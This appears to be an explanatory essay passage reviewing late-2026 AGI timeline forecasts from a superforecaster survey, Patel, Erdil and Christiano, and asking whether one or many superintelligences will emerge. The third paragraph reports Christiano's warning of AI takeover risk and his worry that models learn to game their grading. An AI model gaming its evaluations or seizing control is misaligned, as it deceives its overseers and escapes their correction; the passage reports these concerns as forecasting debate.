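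In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. This definition compares AI with individual professionals, and a dozen competing systems could meet it in the same year.

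Several well-known people gave earlier dates or warnings in November 2026. Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

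The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate that Patel published. He gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Christiano warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

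None of these three forecasts covers whether there will be one superintelligence or many. Erdil's comes closest, but even under his forecast, several companies could go through an intelligence explosion together. In an earlier conversation, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and the researcher Matthew Barnett considered a world of decentralised agents and economic forces as an alternative to the usual story of a single AGI.
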